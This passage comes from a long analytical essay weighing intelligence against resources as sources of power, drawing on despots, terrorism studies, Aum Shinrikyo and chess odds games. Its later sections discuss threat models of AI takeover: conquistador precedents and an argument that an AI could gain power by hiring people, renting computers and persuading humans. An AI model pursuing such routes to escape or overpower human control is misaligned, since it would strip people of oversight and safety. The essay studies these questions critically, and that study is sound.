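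*Joseph Stalin*, by Davies and Harris, summarises a different conclusion that Harris drew from the party's archives. The secretariat could barely cope with the number of appointments it had to make, and there is little evidence that Stalin could use them to build a personal following. The office helped him mainly by giving him information about what officials wanted. Many of them disliked open debate within the party. Stalin encouraged this dislike, which made it harder for his rivals to spread their ideas, and officials voted for him because they thought he served their interests. They became less sure of this when he imposed impossible targets in the First Five-Year Plan, but by then they had helped to destroy the party's means of questioning its leaders.

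If Harris is right, the office gave Stalin less automatic power than people used to think, and his skill in using it mattered more. That skill was largely an understanding of what other people wanted, which IQ tests do not measure. But he still needed the office to learn what thousands of officials wanted, and he would probably have lost the office if Lenin had recovered.

Even as dictator, Stalin needed thousands of people to turn his decisions into action. According to Davies and Harris, the Politburo, the party's top committee, took 89% of its decisions without him during his long holidays in the mid-1930s. He dominated any policy that interested him, but ministries and regional officials constantly frustrated him by protecting their own interests.

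### Ability multiplied by resources

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how ability and resources might combine. Suppose the harm that a malicious agent can do is:

harm = ability × resources

Suppose also that the most able people are four times as able as the least able, while the people with the most resources have a million times as much as those with the least. A million is realistic if resources are counted as the number of people who obey someone. A shopkeeper might have two employees, while Stalin had more than 11 million people in his armed forces in 1945. The figure for ability is only a guess. The model gives these amounts of harm:

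| | Resources of 1 | Resources of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Ability of 4 | 4 | 4,000,000 |

The least able person with an army can do 250,000 times as much harm as the most able person without one. To calculate how much of the difference each factor explains, we can take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

log harm = log ability + log resources

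The base-10 logarithm of ability ranges from 0 to 0.6, and that of resources from 0 to 6. If people are spread evenly over both ranges and the two factors are unrelated, the variance of each logarithm is proportional to the square of its range. The squares are 0.36 and 36, so resources explain 99% of the variance in the logarithm of harm and ability explains 1%.

Ability could still matter enormously to a despot's victims. Quadrupling it adds 3 units of harm at a resource level of 1, but 3 million at a resource level of a million. In the model, more ability always means more harm, but that was probably not true of Mao's Great Leap Forward.

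A more serious objection is that people use ability to win resources, while the model treats the two as unrelated. Stalin, for example, had no police force in 1912 and had to gain control of one later. Small advantages can also multiply over a career. Suppose that reaching the top requires winning eight contests in a row. A contender with an 80% chance of winning each contest will reach the top about 17% of the time, while one with a 40% chance will do so about once in 1,500 attempts, so doubling the chance of winning each contest makes overall success 256 times as likely.

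The evidence on ordinary careers gives a rough idea of how much this changes the result. It suggested a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.5 between cognitive ability and rank. If ability and resources have a correlation of r in the model, and ability gets the credit for all the resources that tend to accompany it, its share of the variance becomes:

share = (1 + 10r)² ÷ (101 + 20r)

The formula includes a 10 because the logarithm of resources varies ten times as widely as that of ability. The share is 1% if r is 0, as before, about 9% if r is 0.2, and about 32% if r is 0.5. If the objection holds, ability matters much more than the simple model suggests, but resources that do not follow from ability still explain most of the difference.

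These percentages are too high if ability and resources go together for some other reason, such as wealthy parents giving their children both a good education and useful connections. If political skills like Stalin's count as ability, the percentages are too low, because the tests behind the correlations do not measure those skills. Nobody has a good estimate of how much a person's resources depend on ability in the broad sense of being able to achieve goals.

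An able despot is also limited by the resources available to him. Enver Hoxha, a well-read admirer of Stalin, ruled Albania for four decades using similar methods, and his government executed about 6,000 people for political reasons. Albania had just over a million people when he took power. His government executed roughly the same share of the population as the Soviet Union did in 1937 and 1938, but Stalin's police shot more than a hundred times as many people.

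## Do cleverer attackers kill more people than better-resourced ones?

Terrorists command far fewer people than despots do, but researchers can count the deaths from each attack and compare attackers. Nobody appears to have tested the IQs of a large group of terrorists and compared their scores with the harm each one did. The closest substitute is a study of suicide bombers' education and age.

### Suicide bombers' education and age

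*Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) uses Israeli Security Agency reports on Palestinian suicide attacks between September 2000 and August 2005. These made up 0.6% of Palestinian attacks then but caused about half of the Israeli deaths. Excluding cases with missing information left 148 bombers and 135 attacks, averaging 3.7 deaths each. The bombers' average age was 21, and 18% had some education beyond high school, compared with 8% of all Palestinians.

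The organisations that sent the bombers seem to have saved the more capable ones for the targets they considered most important. Each additional year of age raised a bomber's chance of attacking a city of more than 50,000 people by 4 percentage points. Education made no difference to the size of the city a bomber attacked, but educated bombers were 14 percentage points less likely to attack a military target. Attacks on civilians killed 5.0 people on average, compared with 0.3 for attacks on military targets.

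Benmelech and Berrebi then estimated how education and age affected the number of deaths when the type of target, the organisation and the type of attack were the same. Their results imply that in a large city, an educated bomber killed about 1.7 more people than an uneducated one. They write that the difference was roughly four to six, but the figure of four (3.99) is the gap between education's effect in a large city and its effect in a smaller place, where educated bombers killed 2.34 fewer people than uneducated ones. Subtracting 2.34 from 3.99 gives about 1.7, and the same subtraction for bombers who were not caught gives about 1.2. By comparison, attacks in large cities killed 4.8 more people on average than attacks elsewhere.

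Education had a clearer link with whether the attack happened at all. Forty-two of the 148 bombers panicked, changed their minds, aroused suspicion or failed in some other way before reaching their target. About 3 of the 27 educated bombers (11%) failed like this, compared with 39 of the other 121 (32%). The bombers who failed were also three years younger on average.

Education is a poor stand-in for intelligence. The correlation between the two was 0.56 in Strenze's Western samples. If it were the same among these bombers, the educated ones would have had an average IQ about 15 points higher than the rest. But getting into university also depends on money and family. Benmelech and Berrebi add that organisations may see education as a sign of commitment, and a committed bomber is less likely to turn back.

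The organisations may also have trusted older and better-educated recruits more and given them easier missions or better preparation. These recruits would then have succeeded more often even if they were no more able. Benmelech and Berrebi got similar results after allowing for the target and its distance from the bomber's home, but they acknowledge that they can't rule this explanation out.

Records of terrorism also tend to omit failures. An earlier study by Berrebi found that 55% of Palestinian suicide bombers had some higher education, three times the figure in the later data. It left out bombers who had been caught or had killed nobody, and these were less educated on average. The two studies also covered different years, so the missing failures may not explain the whole gap. Anyone who studies only successful attackers will overestimate how able attackers are in general and miss that,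 in these data, ability mainly helped attackers avoid failure.

Even after these allowances, more capable bombers were probably somewhat more dangerous, mainly because they were more likely to reach the target. But all the factors Benmelech and Berrebi measured, including the target and the organisation, explained only about a quarter of the variance in deaths. Much of the rest was probably chance, such as how many people happened to be on a bus. The deadliest bomber in the sample, who killed 29 people, had only finished high school.

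### What makes an organisation deadly

A bomber depends on other people to recruit him, supply him and choose his target. In *The Nature of the Beast*, Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) looked for features of terrorist organisations that predict how many people they kill. Organisations killed more people if they were larger, controlled territory or had more connections to other groups. Ideology also predicted deaths, but state sponsorship, the organisation's age and the characteristics of its home country did not.

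Asal, Phillips and Rethemeyer, in *Friends, Enemies, and Rivals*, returned to the question with yearly data on 580 organisations from 1998 to 2007. Their best model implies these differences in deaths per year when everything else in the model is equal:

| Feature of the organisation | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|
| One more ally | 8% more |
| One more rival | 28% more |
| Ten times as many members | 13% more |
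| Income from smuggling | 48% more |
| Both religious and ethnic-nationalist aims | 111% more |

Allies can share weapons, information and training, and rivals give an organisation a reason to outdo them. Controlling territory no longer made a significant difference. Neither did state support, perhaps because governments that pay for terrorism also restrain it.

These results fit the claim that resources matter, but not the claim that more money always means more deaths. An organisation's aims and rivalries, which affect how much it wants to kill, were linked to deaths at least as strongly as its size and alliances were. The figure for members is also rough, because Asal and colleagues assumed that any organisation of unknown size had fewer than 100 members. Causation may also run the other way, since a group that has killed many people will attract allies and make enemies more easily. None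 of the variables measures how intelligent the members or leaders were, so the studies can't compare the effect of resources with that of intelligence.

*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) analysed more than 10,000 attacks by 910 organisations and found that large organisations killed more people because they attacked more often. Their individual attacks were no deadlier than those of small organisations. Experienced organisations also attacked more often than new ones, but their individual attacks were no deadlier either. The median wait for the next attack was 124 days after an organisation's first attack and 21 days after its 25th.

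Clauset and Gleditsch attribute this acceleration mainly to labour. An attack brings publicity and recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks at the same time. They think learning from experience plays a smaller part. They inferred this, because they had only one rough estimate of each organisation's maximum size and could not track its growth. Organisations that reach a 25th attack may also have been unusually capable from the beginning. Still, later attacks killed no more people than earlier ones, which is evidence against the idea that organisations gained skill with practice and that this made their attacks deadlier.

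### Attackers who work alone

Lone attackers are a useful comparison because they have their own abilities but no organisation. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) compared lone and group attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. The average group attack killed almost one person and the average lone attack about half as many, according to Phillips's summary in *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* (Good Authority, 2016). War on the Rocks cites the sociologist Ramon Spaaij's figures of 0.62 deaths per lone attack and 1.6 per terrorist attack of any kind in the countries he studied.

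Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* attributes the gap to division of labour. In a group, different people can choose the target, gather supplies and carry out the attack, while a lone attacker must do everything, and some cannot do any of it. In 2003, Dwight Watson drove his tractor to Washington and threatened to set off explosives, but he surrendered after two days and turned out to have no weapons.

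In the United States, however, Phillips found that lone attackers were generally deadlier than groups. He thinks this is because groups have to communicate, and American police and intelligence agencies are unusually good at monitoring communications. Kilberg (2012), in *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure*, notes that a group's need to stay hidden often conflicts with its aim of organising efficiently. Wong, Jung and Heger (2012), in *Organizing for Resistance*, regard central control and specialised roles as necessary but not sufficient for large-scale, sustained violence. Both are difficult for a group to maintain under close surveillance.

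Turner, Chermak and Freilich compared only attackers who meant to kill, using 230 fatal attacks by extremists in the United States. A group member caused about 0.6 deaths for every death a lone attacker caused, though most of the differences were marginal. The gap was wider when they also counted injuries. But they compared attacks with the same type of weapon and the same number of attackers, which removes two of the main things a group can add. And because every attack in the sample killed somebody, the sample left out people like Watson.

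Individual cases suggest that lone attackers' intelligence is a poor guide to how many people they kill. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", entered Harvard at 16, became a mathematics professor at Berkeley and scored 136 on an IQ test after his arrest. His bombs killed three people during the 17 years he evaded the FBI. In 2016 a security guard with no comparable academic record killed 49 people in one night at an Orlando nightclub. Kaczynski mostly chose individual victims, so he was not trying to kill as many people as possible. His intelligence probably helped him stay free, but staying free also required him to work alone and slowly.

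### Aum Shinrikyo

A lone attacker lacks people and money, and many terrorist groups lack expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had all three, and its leader wanted to bring about the end of the world. If educated members, large funds and the will to kill were enough for mass murder, Aum should have achieved it.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. In 1990 it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse, and after this humiliation he decided to hasten it. The cult spent millions more on chemical and biological weapons. The head of its biological programme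 had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

The biological programme apparently never harmed anyone outside the cult, despite repeated attempts over several years. On 20 March 1995, members released a nerve agent from the chemical programme on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The attack fell far short of the apocalypse that Asahara wanted, and it led to his arrest and that of his inner circle.

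*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) gives the best account of what went wrong, based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. The leaders were recalling events from many years earlier, and some were on death row, so their testimony may be mistaken or self-serving.

One cause of failure was a lack of practical experience. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research, said that biological work requires "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the programme had a scientific education but lacked this feel for the organisms he was using. Members also moved to each new stage without checking that the previous one had worked, and they released material even though their own tests had given them no reason to think it was harmful.

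Secrecy made these problems worse. The cult avoided ordinary suppliers in case the police later traced its purchases. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land deal in 1990, members thought a raid was imminent and dismantled their weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed.

Asahara was another obstacle. The cult revived its biological programme in 1992, seemingly on his whim. It also kept switching between ideas, including plasma guns and machines to cause earthquakes. His followers probably found it hard to tell him that a project was hopeless. In 1989 the cult had killed a member who lost faith and tried to leave. After the biological programme failed repeatedly, Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of such weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

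Bleek thinks Aum failed as much through bungling as through the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be more competent. He also points out that the cult's members persisted after every failure and became bolder when nobody punished them. Aum is therefore good evidence that education, money and malice are not enough to kill on a vast scale, but weaker evidence about intelligence, because a more intelligent leader might have noticed the errors, listened to bad news and hired people with the right experience.

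### Know-how

People often call the practical skill that Aum lacked "tacit knowledge", meaning knowledge that people can't fully put into words. Someone can read many books about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one. Intelligent people learn such skills faster, but they still need practice, time and usually a teacher.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that even governments have struggled to develop biological weapons because having the right information and experts is not enough. In the American and Soviet programmes, success also depended on how managers organised the work and whether people could learn from each other. Secrecy restricts this learning, which puts hidden programmes at a particular disadvantage.

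Ouagrham-Gormley's article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives a Soviet example. A factory in Kazakhstan had trained scientists, the support of a superpower and detailed written instructions from the institute that had designed a weapon, but its staff couldn't produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years. Some of the knowledge was shared across teams, so no single expert could have supplied it, and she doubts that written guidance from an AI system could either.

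Know-how blurs the distinction between clever attackers and well-resourced ones. Attackers with enough time and ability can develop it themselves, or they can get it from someone who already has it, in which case it is a resource like any other.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the best evidence from terrorism that know-how and a good plan can make up for a lack of money. The American commission that investigated the attacks estimated that they cost al-Qaeda roughly half a million dollars. They killed nearly 3,000 people, more than 200 times as many as Aum's attack on the subway. Al-Qaeda developed no new weapon, but its planners were cunning enough to use airliners that other people had built and paid for. Benmelech and Berrebi note that 12 of the 19 hijackers had been to university and at least seven had formal flight training. But al-Qaeda also had camps in Afghanistan, where a friendly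 government let it train recruits, and none of its other attacks killed nearly as many people. Even this attack killed only about as many people as Stalin's police shot, on average, every three or four days in 1937 and 1938.

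## How far can superior skill make up for fewer resources?

Al-Qaeda's planners did enormous damage with little money in 2001, but nobody can measure how clever their plan was. Chess players can measure both skill and resources. A much stronger player can even out a game by giving "odds", which means starting without one or more pieces. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points besides the king.

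The Elo system measures skill by giving every player a rating based on past results. It predicts the weaker player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap between the ratings ÷ 400))

A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about one point in eleven games. A player must reach a rating of 2400 to become an international master and 2500 to become a grandmaster.

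### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes a series of games against Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any human, in which Stockfish started with fewer pieces. An online calculator put titotal's rating at about 1100, and Stockfish's was about 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo rating formula would give titotal one win in 1.3 million games.

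| Stockfish starts without | Material, titotal to Stockfish | Games | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | 10, with one loss | About 90% |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | Losses and wins alternated in the first four | About 50% |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | About 20 before the first draw, then 30 more before the first win | About 2% |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | A few | 0% |

A player would normally need a rating of about 3900 to beat Stockfish nine times out of ten, so the queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to titotal. The winning method was simply to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, a material lead of 39 points to 30 becomes 27 to 18, an advantage of 50% instead of 30%. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

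An extra rook helped titotal far less than two extra bishops, although it is worth only one point less. The rook starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game, so titotal had to survive the opening on nearly equal terms and had normally lost most of the lead before the rook could help. An army on the wrong continent is likewise of little use early in a war.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that nobody needs to know the details to predict the winner. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that for any level of intelligence there is some shortage of resources that it can't overcome. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they might have the world's armies on their side while the AI still relied on them for electricity.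 They might also beat it with the help of a less intelligent AI that they could control.

titotal acknowledges that the games don't show how large an advantage humanity would need. Real conflicts involve secrets, inventions and betrayal, which all favour the more intelligent side. The weaker player also needs some skill to use extra resources. titotal quotes the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to a much stronger father who played without his queen.

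### Programs that expect mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this experiment because it picks the move that works best against perfect replies. That makes sense when the pieces are equal and the opponent is strong. When Stockfish starts a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so this method gives little basis for choosing one that would confuse an amateur. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. The side with fewer pieces often has to accept an even worse position to get a chance of winning.

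Volunteers have built versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, that play this way. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained the network on games it started without a knight, against a program that imitates strong human players. One version, LeelaQueenOdds, specialises in playing without a queen.

In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) found that extra computation made a chess program play worse when it had the wrong model of its opponent. He compared two search methods against the same opponent, with the program starting each game without its queen. The standard method concentrates more on the opponent's best replies as it examines more positions. Joshi's method stops updating its forecast of those replies early on, so it continues to allow for mistakes. At 800 positions per move, the program won 35% of games with the standard method and 58%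 with Joshi's. At 20,000 positions per move, its win rate fell to 25% with the standard method and rose to 82% with Joshi's.

Leela has since beaten many titled players from large deficits. Marcogio9 reports a match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives two sets of results at rook odds:

| Leela starts without | Time for each human player | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
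|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Titled players in Jerusalem | 9, 5, 3 |

In Jerusalem in November 2025, the chess engine Leela moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once, while its opponents could take their time. Even so, everyone who beat it when it started without one of its rooks scored at least 97% for accuracy, measured by comparing their moves with Stockfish's.

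In a harder test in March 2026, Leela played without its queen against opponents missing only a knight, a deficit of 6 points. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 games in a row. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won the prize with a score of 20 to 14, and no other player matched Leela's score.

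At full queen odds, the handicap at which titotal won 90% of games, people need to be close to international master strength to break even in fast games. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1100 would then score about one point in 1,800 games, although the formula is unreliable for such a large rating gap. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best fast players, could only draw a short match of extremely fast games against LeelaQueenOdds.

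Much of Leela's success comes from playing fast games. Kaufman estimates that, at rook odds, strong players perform about 600 rating points better with 90 minutes than with three. The online records probably overstate Leela's strength too. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller starting advantage, while people who are losing keep trying.

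Even with these reservations, the results show that titotal greatly underestimated how large a deficit superior skill can overcome. The extra queen is worth 9 points against either program, but it protects a human much less from the one that expects human mistakes. For an agent facing opponents with more resources, knowing their weaknesses can therefore help more than calculating further ahead.

titotal's basic claim survives, because a large enough deficit still defeats Leela. One person who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat it after roughly nine attempts when it started without both bishops and both knights, a deficit of 12 points. After a few exchanges, Leela had so few pieces left that the beginner could check every threat.

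### What Cortés and Pizarro had on their side

Unlike a chess player, a conqueror can add to a small force by recruiting the enemy's subjects. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from the conquests of the sixteenth century that a small force can take over large parts of the world with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. It concludes that an AI might not need godlike abilities to do the same.

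Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés into the city, where Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. The people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520, killing many of them. Cortés returned in May 1521 and captured the city in August.

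By then Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his side. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had fought for decades. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the story that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Cortés began with very few resources, but he won with an army roughly as large as the one defending the city.

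Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He invited the emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting, killed his attendants and captured him. Atahualpa's officers hesitated to attack while Pizarro held him, and Pizarro used the emperor's authority to give orders to the Incas. After killing Atahualpa, Pizarro allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppet emperors. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. The Spaniards needed about 40 years to control the whole region.

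Disease helped both Cortés and Pizarro. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor within about three months of his taking power. It also killed many of Cortés's allies but few Spaniards, because most had survived it as children. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived. Atahualpa and his half-brother then fought a civil war over the throne, and Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro captured him.

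Several readers told Kokotajlo that he had underrated disease, so he limited his conclusion to times of chaos. He removed the limit after reading three long histories of the conquests. His best example of success without plague or civil war is Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he wanted to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling the empires behind them. *Myths of military revolution* attributes European expansion in this period partly to local allies, and especially to the Europeans' deference to states they could not defeat.

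Historians disagree about how much Spanish weapons contributed. Restall thinks the steel sword mattered more than guns or horses. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education reviewer agrees that the sword was effective but finds Restall less convincing when he disputes that Spanish weapons were generally superior. The Macmillan textbook *Making Historical Arguments* lists iron, horses and gunpowder among Cortés's advantages but concludes that weapons alone could not have overcome the Aztecs' numbers.

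Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they knew the country better. He thinks they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spaniards had learned from earlier conquests. But Restall, as reported by the Native American news organisation ICT, considers the Aztecs accomplished diplomats and attributes their defeat to disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel. The Tlaxcalans also had their own reasons for using Cortés against the Aztecs, their old enemy.

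None of this suggests that Cortés was more intelligent than Moctezuma. The conquests are good evidence that a small group can gain enormous power by exploiting other people's quarrels, but poor evidence of how much extra intelligence helps. Kokotajlo argues that his case is stronger if the Spaniards were no more cunning than their enemies, because an AI would not need superior cunning either. But the AI would then need other advantages in place of the smallpox, steel and Tlaxcalan allies that helped Cortés.

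Kokotajlo also denies that he chose only the successes, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and both fell. But expeditions elsewhere in the Americas failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had fought beside Pizarro in Peru, brought more than 600 men to Florida in 1539. He spent three years searching for another rich empire and died without conquering one. He had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks was decisive, but he found no emperor whose capture would have given him control of millions of people.

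### How often weaker sides win wars

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguin-Toft examined 200 wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 2003. The weaker side won 28.5% of them. Its share rose from 12% in 1800–49 to 21% in 1850–99, 35% in 1900–49 and 51% in 1950–99.

Arreguin-Toft measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if that side still had at least five times the other's power. These wars were often less one-sided than that ratio suggests. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy would have about ten times the power before halving and five times after, so their war would just qualify.

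He thinks strategy explains the results better than the balance of power does. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces in battle, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. According to his figures, reproduced in a French Ministry of Defence summary of the book (2013), the weaker side won 23% of the 151 wars in which both sides took the same approach, and 64% of the 22 in which they took opposite approaches.

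As in the contrast between Stockfish and Leela, a weaker side does better if it avoids the kind of contest in which the other's resources count most. The evidence for this in war is much weaker, though. The 64 percent success rate comes from only 14 victories in 22 wars, and commanders choose a strategy partly according to terrain, popular support and their chances of success. Arreguin-Toft also considers explanations unrelated to skill, including the spread of modern weapons and the rise of nationalism, and it is hard to believe that the leaders of weaker sides became four times as able between 1800 and 1950.

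Many of these victories are also poor models for a takeover. North Vietnam won by holding out until the United States withdrew, and never had to occupy American territory. An agent that wants to rule its opponents would have to do more than persuade them to leave. North Vietnam also had weapons from China and the Soviet Union, which a count of its own people and soldiers leaves out.

### Cats, emus and other people

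Some sceptics think a superior mind would struggle most with getting others to cooperate. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study feline psychology for years, but he could do nothing if the cat refused to go in. An AI on a server would face a similar problem, because it would have no body and would have to persuade people to do what it wanted. Cegłowski adds that even Albert Einstein, who could use his arms, would have had to rely on force, and the cat might have fought back hard. The argument still circulates, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the story in June.

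Intelligent agents can fail even when they work as a group. In 1932, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging crops, but the birds scattered and the soldiers gave up.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replies in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that Hawking could have hired someone to move the cat. An AI with an internet connection could likewise send emails, trade shares, hire freelancers and rent computers. People are also easier than cats to influence through text alone, because they understand offers, threats and arguments. On the emus, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Australia's later experience with emus fits this argument. The government of Western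 Australia offered a bounty, and hunters claimed it more than 57,000 times in six months of 1934.

The reply shows that a mind without a body isn't helpless, but such a mind still needs resources. Hawking would have needed money and someone willing to move the cat. Moving a cat is harmless, but a worker asked to help with something plainly harmful might refuse or call the police. Repeated encounters also help an agent only if it survives its first failure. The emus could not stop the Australian government from trying again, but people might be able to shut down an AI after its first clumsy attempt.

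Adam Elkus makes a more political version of the objection in his New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid*. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and in secret. He needed to know who would resist and who would collaborate, but he depended on a chain of informants, spies and officers who told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Elkus calls the many ways people and events frustrate a plan "friction", a term from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, and complains that only the humans encounter it in stories of AI takeover.

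Elkus thinks people would confound a scheming machine much as they already confound simpler ones. Uber and Lyft drivers have worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. Fake users produce fake clicks, so some of the data an AI might use to learn about people is false. Health authorities could not get Americans to wear masks consistently during the pandemic, a task Elkus considers trivial compared with conquering humanity. People defending themselves would also have their own AI tools. He accepts that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios.

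One reply is that friction affects the defenders as well. If officials could not persuade a whole country to wear masks, they might also struggle to organise a united response to a dangerous AI. An attacker may need far fewer people to cooperate. Some cities in Mexico stayed loyal to the Aztecs or tried to remain neutral, but Cortés found enough allies to win.

Putin's failure also resembles Stockfish's in that both relied on a wrong picture of the opponent. Stockfish lost to titotal partly because its calculations were based on a much better player, while Putin expected the Ukrainians to resist much less than they did. A planner who understood the Ukrainians better might have chosen differently, but it's harder to say whether an AI could gain that understanding. Leela's developers had a program that imitated human players, and they could test their changes in hundreds of thousands of real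 games. Nobody has comparable records of secret plots and invasions, and a plotter can't practise on the same government a thousand times.

Putin's invasion of Ukraine, like Mao's Great Leap Forward, did enormous harm even though the plan behind it failed. His attempt to take Kyiv collapsed within weeks, but he still had an army, and the war has since killed hundreds of thousands of people.

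## Do findings about people apply to a mind far beyond the human range?

Putin, Cortés and the chief executives in the Swedish registers all had human minds. A superintelligence would not, so evidence about people may be a poor guide to what it could do. The objection has five steps:

1. People differ little in intelligence compared with the gap between species.
2. If the members of a group are nearly alike in some ability, that ability explains little about which of them succeed. IQ could therefore have a weak correlation with success among people even if intelligence were an enormous source of power.
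3. The gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is much wider, and humans have almost all the power.
4. A superintelligence would be at least as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.
5. It would therefore probably gain power over humans.

Steps 1 and 2 describe range restriction on the scale of all possible minds. Researchers can't correct for it as they do with job applicants, because nobody has tested a superintelligence. If these steps are right, studies of careers can't prove that a superintelligence would be weak, but the steps don't show that it would be powerful. That conclusion depends on the comparison with chimpanzees.

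Even a weak correlation between intelligence and power can imply great power at extreme levels of intelligence. Suppose IQ and power had a correlation of 0.3, higher IQ caused the extra power, and the relationship stayed linear at every level of IQ. A mind 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would then be 6 standard deviations above average in power, a level reached by about one person in a billion. This isn't a forecast, because "20 standard deviations" of IQ has no clear meaning for a machine, and in Sweden the relationship between intelligence and earnings already flattened among the highest earners.

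### How wide is the human range?

*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) disputes the idea that people are nearly alike in intelligence. It quotes a scale that puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the "village idiot" at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher. Chess ratings show a much wider human range. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600. Carlsen's peak is therefore about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfection. Computers took about four decades and about a million times more computing power to get from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

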